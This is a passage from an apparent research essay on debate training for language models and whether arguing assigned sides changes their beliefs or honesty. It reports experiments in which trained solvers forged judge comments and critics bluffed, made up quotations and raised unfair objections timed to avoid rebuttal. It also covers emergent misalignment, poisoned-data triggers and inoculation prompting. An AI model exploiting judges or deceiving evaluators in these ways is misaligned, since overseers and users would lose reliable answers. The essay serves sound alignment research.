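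A text's general slant may also affect a model's answers more than its arguments do. Geng and colleagues had models read long political works and then answer survey questions on subjects such as gun control. On a small set of questions, Grok 4 changed its answer about 90% of the time after reading conservative works. It still did so when the researchers blanked out the 200 sentences most closely related to each question. Thinking of good arguments seems to be an important part of how people persuade themselves. If a model's answers can follow the tone of a text whose most relevant sentences are missing, its shift is probably different in kind from a person's, even when the two look the same on a rating scale.

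### How firmly models hold what they say

How much a change of answer means depends on how stable the first answer was. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) tested six models, mostly small or older ones, on 1,236 yes-or-no questions. They sent each model persuasive messages for the wrong answer over up to four turns. After each turn, they asked the question again but left that exchange out of the conversation so that it could not influence later answers.

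Models differed widely. Under plain persuasion, GPT-4o-mini avoided being talked out of a correct answer on 84% of general-knowledge questions, and Llama 3.2-3B on 4%. On medical questions, the figures were 43% and 1.5%. These percentages somewhat overstate resistance, because they include questions the model had wrong from the start. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights averaged 49%, and the version with 72 billion averaged 33%.

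Asking models to state their confidence made them give way sooner, though Huang and colleagues had expected it to make them firmer. Further training on examples of failed resistance brought GPT-4o-mini's resistance to nearly 99% but left that of the Llama models below 14%.

A model that abandons a correct answer after one message may hardly have believed it. Carro and colleagues' stability test would not detect this, because it included no counterarguments to the model's answers. Researchers who want to know whether debating changes a model's views should therefore also measure how easily those views change without a debate.

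Changed answers also don't show whether the model's belief or its candor has changed. GPT-4o might still have represented Putin internally as a bad leader while giving ratings that fitted its essay, even though the researchers had asked for its true perceptions. Geng and colleagues looked at actions as well as answers, for example by asking a model what it would do as the official in charge and having another model judge which side the decision favored. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its answers, while the other three models changed their answers more often. Such mismatches are a reason not to rely on stated answers alone, but the context can influence actions just as easily as answers. Geng and colleagues left the models' internal states to future work.

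### Why a shift may vanish in a new conversation

Geng and colleagues define a shift in stated belief as a change in the probabilities of a model's answers:

$$p(y \mid x, \varnothing) \;\to\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

Here *x* is the question, *y* is the answer, *c* is the earlier text in the conversation, and $\varnothing$ means there is no earlier text. The weights are the same on both sides. In a new conversation, *c* is empty again, so the model gives each answer with the same probability as it did before the debate.

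Lehr and colleagues relied on this. They switched off ChatGPT's memory feature, which can carry information between conversations, and started a new conversation for every essay. They also asked each of the four questions about Putin in a separate branch, so that one rating could not affect the next. Nobody could do this with a student, who answers the second question having already written the essay and answered the first.

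The shift can return in a new conversation if text from the debate is carried into it. For example, a memory feature might save a note of what the model concluded in an earlier debate. A model that works on one long task may also keep the debate in its context for days. Geng and colleagues measured answers straight after the debates, so they don't know whether a shift fades when the same conversation moves on to other subjects. A developer might also train the model on its debates, which would change the weights, so starting a new conversation would no longer undo the shift.

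This makes it unusually easy to check whether a debate caused a model's odd answer. Researchers can ask the model the same question several times, because answers vary by chance, each time in a new conversation with no saved notes. If the odd answer disappears, it came from the debate transcript. If it keeps coming back, the model would have given it without the debate, and the explanation must lie in its weights.

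## What the human evidence predicts about debate training

Research on people offers four reasons why arguing a side might change a speaker's beliefs: discomfort, self-observation, one-sided search and the advantage of sounding sincere. Each applies to debate training only if something in the training process has the same effect.

### Which human mechanisms have a counterpart

The discomfort people feel when arguing against their own view probably has no counterpart in debate training. The size of each adjustment to the weights depends on the reward and on how probable the speech already was, not on whether the speech clashed with what the model says elsewhere. A model might have learned from human writing to express unease about arguing against its own view, but training would strengthen that habit only if it won votes.

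Self-observation, Bem's idea that people infer their own attitudes as an outside observer would, is more promising. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives a similar account of language models. It describes a model as able to simulate many characters, one of which, the Assistant that users talk to, is refined by later training. On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant, and rewarding a reply makes the Assistant more like whoever would give that reply to that prompt. If the prompt says that chance assigned the Assistant to defend answer B, a speech for B reveals little about its opinions, but the same speech in reply to a plain question suggests that the Assistant believes B or is willing to mislead people. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior their account explains, but it predicts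 that the wording of the debate instructions should affect what the model learns besides how to argue.

Debate training also encourages one-sided search, because a debater is rewarded for noticing a good opposing argument only if it can answer it. Training makes the model more likely to produce arguments that win, and it could repeat them when it later considers the same question without an assigned side. The habit of searching for only one side's arguments could also carry over. Kenton and colleagues' debaters reasoned in private before each speech, and their training rewarded whatever private reasoning led to votes. A model that had learned to look only for usable points might keep doing so when a user wanted balanced advice, and its answer would then be sincere but badly supported.

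Von Hippel and Trivers argued that people deceive themselves to avoid giving away their lies to others. An AI judge reads only text, so a debater can work out in private that its answer is wrong and still argue for it smoothly. Even so, when Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers on purpose, it sometimes wrote remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training should discourage such remarks, but a model can avoid them either by concealing what it knows or by changing what it believes. Concealment is more practical when sides are assigned, because no single belief fits both sides of a question.

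If sincerity helped debaters win, the reward would push a debater towards believing its case. Carro and colleagues' debaters did win more often when defending their own views, but perhaps only because the judge shared those views.

| Human mechanism | Prediction for a debate-trained model | Deciding observation |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | Beliefs shift more after training on sides the model rejects than on sides it has no view about | Compare the two shifts after equal amounts of training |
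| Self-observation | Plain answers shift less if the prompt says that the side was assigned | Train two copies on the same speeches with different prompts |
| One-sided search | Plain answers leave out more objections | Count the objections before and after training |
| Concealing insincerity | Beliefs shift more if the judge can detect insincerity | Change the judge and compare the debaters' internal states |

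### What cancels and what does not

Suppose that arguing "yes" on some question raises a model's estimate of "yes" by 3.5 points, and arguing "no" lowers it by 3.5. That is about half the gap in factual beliefs between the two sides at the debating tournaments. Nobody has measured the figure for a model, but the argument requires only that the two shifts be equal. Suppose also that every debate strengthens a habit of saying whatever persuades the judge, by some amount *h*, whichever side the model is on. After a number of debates on each side, the totals are

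$$\text{shift in belief} = 3.5\,(n_{\text{yes}} - n_{\text{no}}), \qquad \text{growth of the habit} = h\,(n_{\text{yes}} + n_{\text{no}})$$

After ten debates on each side, the belief is back where it started, but the habit is stronger by 20*h*. Balanced assignment can therefore keep a model's opinions from shifting but may not keep the model candid.

Arnesen and colleagues' training data had this kind of balance. In each of two training rounds, they added 7,512 pairs of speeches, three for each side of 1,252 questions. If arguing for an answer made the model believe it, the effects of arguing the two sides should have roughly cancelled out.

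There is also some evidence that habits of persuasion carry over to new problems more easily than knowledge does. Kenton and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with only a fifth of the mathematics problems. A model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practiced. A model rewarded for convincing the judge lost less of its advantage on new problems. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A debater could likewise learn something about judges from every debate, but little about the answer to any particular question.

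Arguing both sides doesn't always leave opinions unchanged, however, because the shifts may be unequal, as they were among human debaters. Compared with the adjudicators' estimates, proposers had moved 5.9 points towards their side and opposers 3.1. If a model's opinions shifted by the same amounts, arguing each side once would leave it 2.8 points closer to the proposition.

Training can also become unbalanced if it reinforces speeches according to how often they win, because the side the judge prefers then gets more reinforcement. In Carro and colleagues' simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer to a typical question about 85% of the time, so a model rewarded for wins would have received nearly six times as many rewards for one side as for the other. The imbalance helps if the judge is right, but otherwise it passes the judge's mistakes on to the model. Arnesen and colleagues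 largely avoided the problem by comparing speeches only with others for the same side.

A third possibility is that the pushes are balanced but their size depends on the model's current estimate. Suppose each debate moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards certainty in the assigned side. A model that gives the right answer a 95% probability, then argues once for it and once against it, ends up giving it about 86%. After many more such pairs the probability stays near 50%, so equal practice on both sides would have removed the model's initial confidence in the right answer.

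The argument also doesn't establish whether the surviving habit is bad. Quoting the evidence helps a debater on either side, and so does bluffing if nobody catches it. Whether training strengthens quoting or bluffing depends on the judge and the opponent.

### What happened in actual training

In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, the habits that survived training were fairly good. The debater was a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and half of its speeches defended a wrong answer. By the end of training, it quoted almost twice as much of the story as before. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. It picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often when reading speeches from the trained debater than from the same model before this training.

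The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argued for an assigned answer without an opponent. By contrast, it used 70% fewer quoted words, and nearly everything it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The judge became no more accurate as the consultant became more persuasive. Both models had to defend wrong answers half the time, so being assigned a false position did not by itself determine which habits they learned.

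Rebuttal seems to have contributed little to this. When the judge read consultants' speeches for both answers side by side, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debates. Debates with one speech per side, and so no chance to reply, were judged as accurately as longer ones. At least for questions about short stories, debaters apparently stayed honest more because a rival argued for the other answer than because the rival criticized their arguments.

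Kenton and colleagues did not assign answers. They trained a much stronger model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, as both solver and critic, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. For comparison, they trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with an automatic answer checker.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell as the solver learned to exploit the judge |
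| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer checker | 77.3% | Accuracy leveled off |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer checker. The two-point improvement is modest, and the stability is more useful because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training. The solver trained without a critic learned to insert fake comments from the judge or an opponent, and it did so almost every time by 60% of the way through training. The researchers did not see this behavior when the solver trained with a critic.

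The critic's behavior was less reassuring. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer ones. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers note that short limits also make it harder to explain a subtle mistake. When they weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began to bluff, making up quotations and falsely accusing the solver of misreading the problem.

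Some of these critics had openly adversarial instructions. Others were told to confirm correct solutions and to act as an "Honest Broker" whose primary duty was to the truth. Critics came to quibble under both kinds of instructions. Under the Honest Broker instructions, this was a lapse in candor because the critic had a duty to inform the judge.

The quibbling critic's beliefs may have been unaffected. Kenton and colleagues separately rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it learned to do this reasonably well, so the underlying model could tell good solutions from bad ones. But that critic was trained differently, and finding out what the quibbling critic believed would have required asking it outside the debate.

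The reward could also override a bad instruction. When the researchers told the solver to give a wrong final answer, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. With the weakened judge, they also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. It kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing them. The models' behavior depended more on what won votes than on their instructions, and honesty won votes more reliably for the solver than for the critic. The researchers call this a mild test, because a dishonest habit a model has already learned may be harder to remove than an instruction.

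In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious criticism. In one version the critic learned to say that a solution looked correct and then condemn it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy, since the starting model could already solve most of them and Wells and colleagues had to restrict how much it reasoned. But in both experiments solvers gave better answers while critics learned to criticize unfairly, and Kenton and colleagues needed word limits to keep the critic from winning that way.

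### Honesty after the debate

None of these experiments seems to have tested whether a debate-trained model is honest after the debates end, when a user simply takes its answer. Arnesen and colleagues measured how often debaters won, how accurate the judge was and how the speeches changed. Kenton and colleagues say future work could study how debate training affects a model's tendency to deceive people or tell them what they want to hear.

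The solver's accuracy comes closest, because it concerns the answer a user would eventually get. But before answering, the solver read that an opponent would scrutinize its answers and that it would have to convince a judge. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may also be an honest mistake, and a right one is little evidence of whether the model would admit something inconvenient to it.

This is partly because researchers choose questions with known answers so that they can tell whether debate helps the judge. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou also used verifiable reasoning tasks to train debaters in another version of the game. Such tasks are good for measuring accuracy, but testing candor requires situations in which the model has information and a reason to withhold it.

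Other work suggests that habits learned from one judge can carry over to another. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained to satisfy a judge learned to produce misleadingly impressive outputs, which also scored well on common benchmarks. Arnesen and colleagues found that their debaters' win rates with the training judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, though the skill that carried over may have been good argument. Neither result shows what a model does when nobody is scoring it, but users often resemble judges because they have to decide whether an answer is convincing.

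### Whether a role label contains the habit

Johnson thought that a lawyer could drop the professional pretence among friends because everybody knew it was part of the job. For a model, the text that sets up a debate corresponds to the job. If training ties one-sided persuasion to that text, the model should still answer candidly when asked a question outside a debate.

Research on more harmful habits gives reason to worry. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained to write code with hidden security flaws also began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. This spread from a narrow bad habit to general bad behavior is called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026) that reinforcement learning, the kind of training used for debaters, can cause it too. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic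 reported in 2025 that it can also start when a model learns to exploit its scoring system, as the worst critics did.

Models may learn more than the narrow habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model could learn bad behavior confined to one task, but only when training penalized changes in its behavior elsewhere. General misalignment fitted the training data better and was harder to disrupt.

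Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the spread by changing the instructions during training. If the user asks for insecure code, writing it no longer suggests malice. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, without encouraging bullying the way praise for real bullying would. Telling a debater that it must argue an assigned side should work the same way, because the instruction explains the one-sided speech.

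By this reasoning, the Honest Broker instructions were a poor choice. They told the critic that misleading the judge was a failure, but training then rewarded the critic for quibbling. If each example is evidence about a character, these examples describe someone who promises to be fair and isn't. The adversarial instructions at least told the critic to look for the strongest evidence against the solution. Critics trained under the two versions behaved alike in debates, but they might answer plain questions differently. Comparing their answers would be an easy test of the persona account.

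The label also has to fit the behavior well. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for harmful behavior often failed to produce it in an untrained model, perhaps because the model refused. Telling the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" was more effective. Earlier researchers found that inoculation works better the more strongly the prompt brings out the unwanted behavior. A plain statement such as "your job is to win for this side" may therefore keep a debater's habits within the role better than a milder description would.

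Even successful inoculation doesn't remove the habit. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code behaved well under ordinary instructions, but telling them they were evil brought back the bad behavior fairly easily. Instructions about writing code had some effect too, even instructions to write *secure* code.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how ordinary such cues can be. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained poisonous ingredients, always in dishes with fish. The model gave no harmful answers when someone wrote that they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the person was bored on a *fishing* trip. The researchers also found that inoculation prompts left triggers behind, including prompts similar to them in form but opposite in meaning. The problem was smaller but still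 present when the model learned from its own outputs, as debaters in self-play do.

Adding ordinary conversations to the training data can make the label matter more. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating on programming tasks, under a prompt saying the only goal was to pass the grading script. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, no more than before training. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with a normal prompt, so that only a fifth of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16% under the cheating prompt but did not change under a normal prompt. The clean examples apparently taught the model that the prompt distinguished the two kinds of behavior.

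That separation might be welcome in debaters. A developer could mix debates with candid answers to plain questions in the training data, and the model might learn to be partisan only when told to debate. But labeling data as role-play does not guarantee that it is safe to train on. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, found that fiction and role-play can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

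These experiments used much worse behavior than making the best case for a wrong answer, so they probably exaggerate the danger from debate training. They are more useful for predicting where a debater's habits would show up. A fishing trip is easy to avoid, but people often ask models to justify a conclusion to a skeptical reviewer, which is very similar to a debate. An engineer who asks a model whether its own code is safe and says a colleague will check the answer has recreated much of the solver's prompt. If the habit of persuading is tied to judges and critics, it may return when somebody is inspecting the model's work, which is when candor matters most.

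### Duties for an AI debater

Several of the limits on what lawyers may say for a client could also apply to AI debaters:

| Lawyer's duty | Possible version for a debater | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Make no knowingly false statement of fact | Penalize false quotations and factual claims | Somebody must be able to check them |
| Cite binding law that the opponent missed | Reward disclosure of a decisive fact that the opponent missed | The scorer must know that the fact exists |
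| Do not vouch personally for the client's case | Forbid claims about the debater's own beliefs or the judge's opinion | Tone can still suggest sincerity |
| Disclose all material facts when no opponent is present | Answer plain questions without taking a side | The model must recognize that the debate is over |

The ban on vouching is probably the easiest to introduce. It would cover the solver's trick of writing comments as if they came from the judge. It might also help the judge, because a debater that says "I am certain" is inviting the judge to take its word. Elasky and colleagues found that adding a critic improved the judge's decisions in three of five tests, by 7 to 16 points on their measure, and made no difference in the other two. Judges gained nothing if they merely summarized the critic's position as testimony instead of treating it as a claim to check.

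Marks and colleagues argue that if a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, training it to say that it cannot share them should do less harm than training it to say that it has none, because the false answer teaches the Assistant to lie. A debater can likewise say "the case for this answer is as follows" without pretending to hold a view.

The Honest Broker result suggests that duties will not survive training if they exist only in the instructions. They need to affect the reward. Suppose a critic can win two of the judge's eight votes with a misleading quibble, worth 0.25, and a checker catches one such quibble in four. The penalty for being caught then has to exceed

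$$\frac{0.25}{0.25} = 1$$

to make quibbling unprofitable, which is as much as a critic can earn from winning every vote. If the checker also wrongly penalizes one honest criticism in twenty, honest critics lose 0.05 on average and may become too cautious. Training will meanwhile favor whatever kinds of quibble the checker tends to miss.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward for candor can work when the facts are known. In one of its simulated conversations, a model tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Another model tracks what the buyer believes about the house, and deception is measured by how far those beliefs are from the truth, so misleading omissions count as well as false statements. Training against deception reduced it by 77.6% compared with other models trained to follow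 instructions.

That standard is stricter than the one for lawyers, and it doesn't work very well when sides are assigned. A debater assigned a wrong answer can win only by leaving the judge with a false belief, so training would reward and penalize it for the same result. The penalty could apply only to false beliefs about individual facts and not to the conclusion, as the rules for lawyers do. In designs where the model chooses its own answer, the penalty could apply to both. But debate is meant for questions whose answers the developer can't check, so the developer would usually have to settle for checking quotations and other details.

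Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, makes much the same distinction as the usual defense of lawyers. Its honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it argues a side or writes a persuasive essay at a user's request. When Claude speaks for itself, the rules are stricter than those for an advocate, because they also forbid creating false impressions through selective emphasis or technically true statements. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to give the Assistant a new kind of character to draw on.

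However, Anthropic's rules allow a model to argue a side, while debate training rewards it for winning. A model can write a persuasive essay on request without learning that persuasion is rewarded, but debate training reinforces this thousands of times. Anthropic's rules also depend on the model distinguishing a request to argue a side from a request for its own advice. Suppose a user asks for the best defense of a rental contract, reads it, and then asks, "So should I sign?" It would be dishonest to answer with the same selective emphasis, even though that was acceptable when writing the defense.
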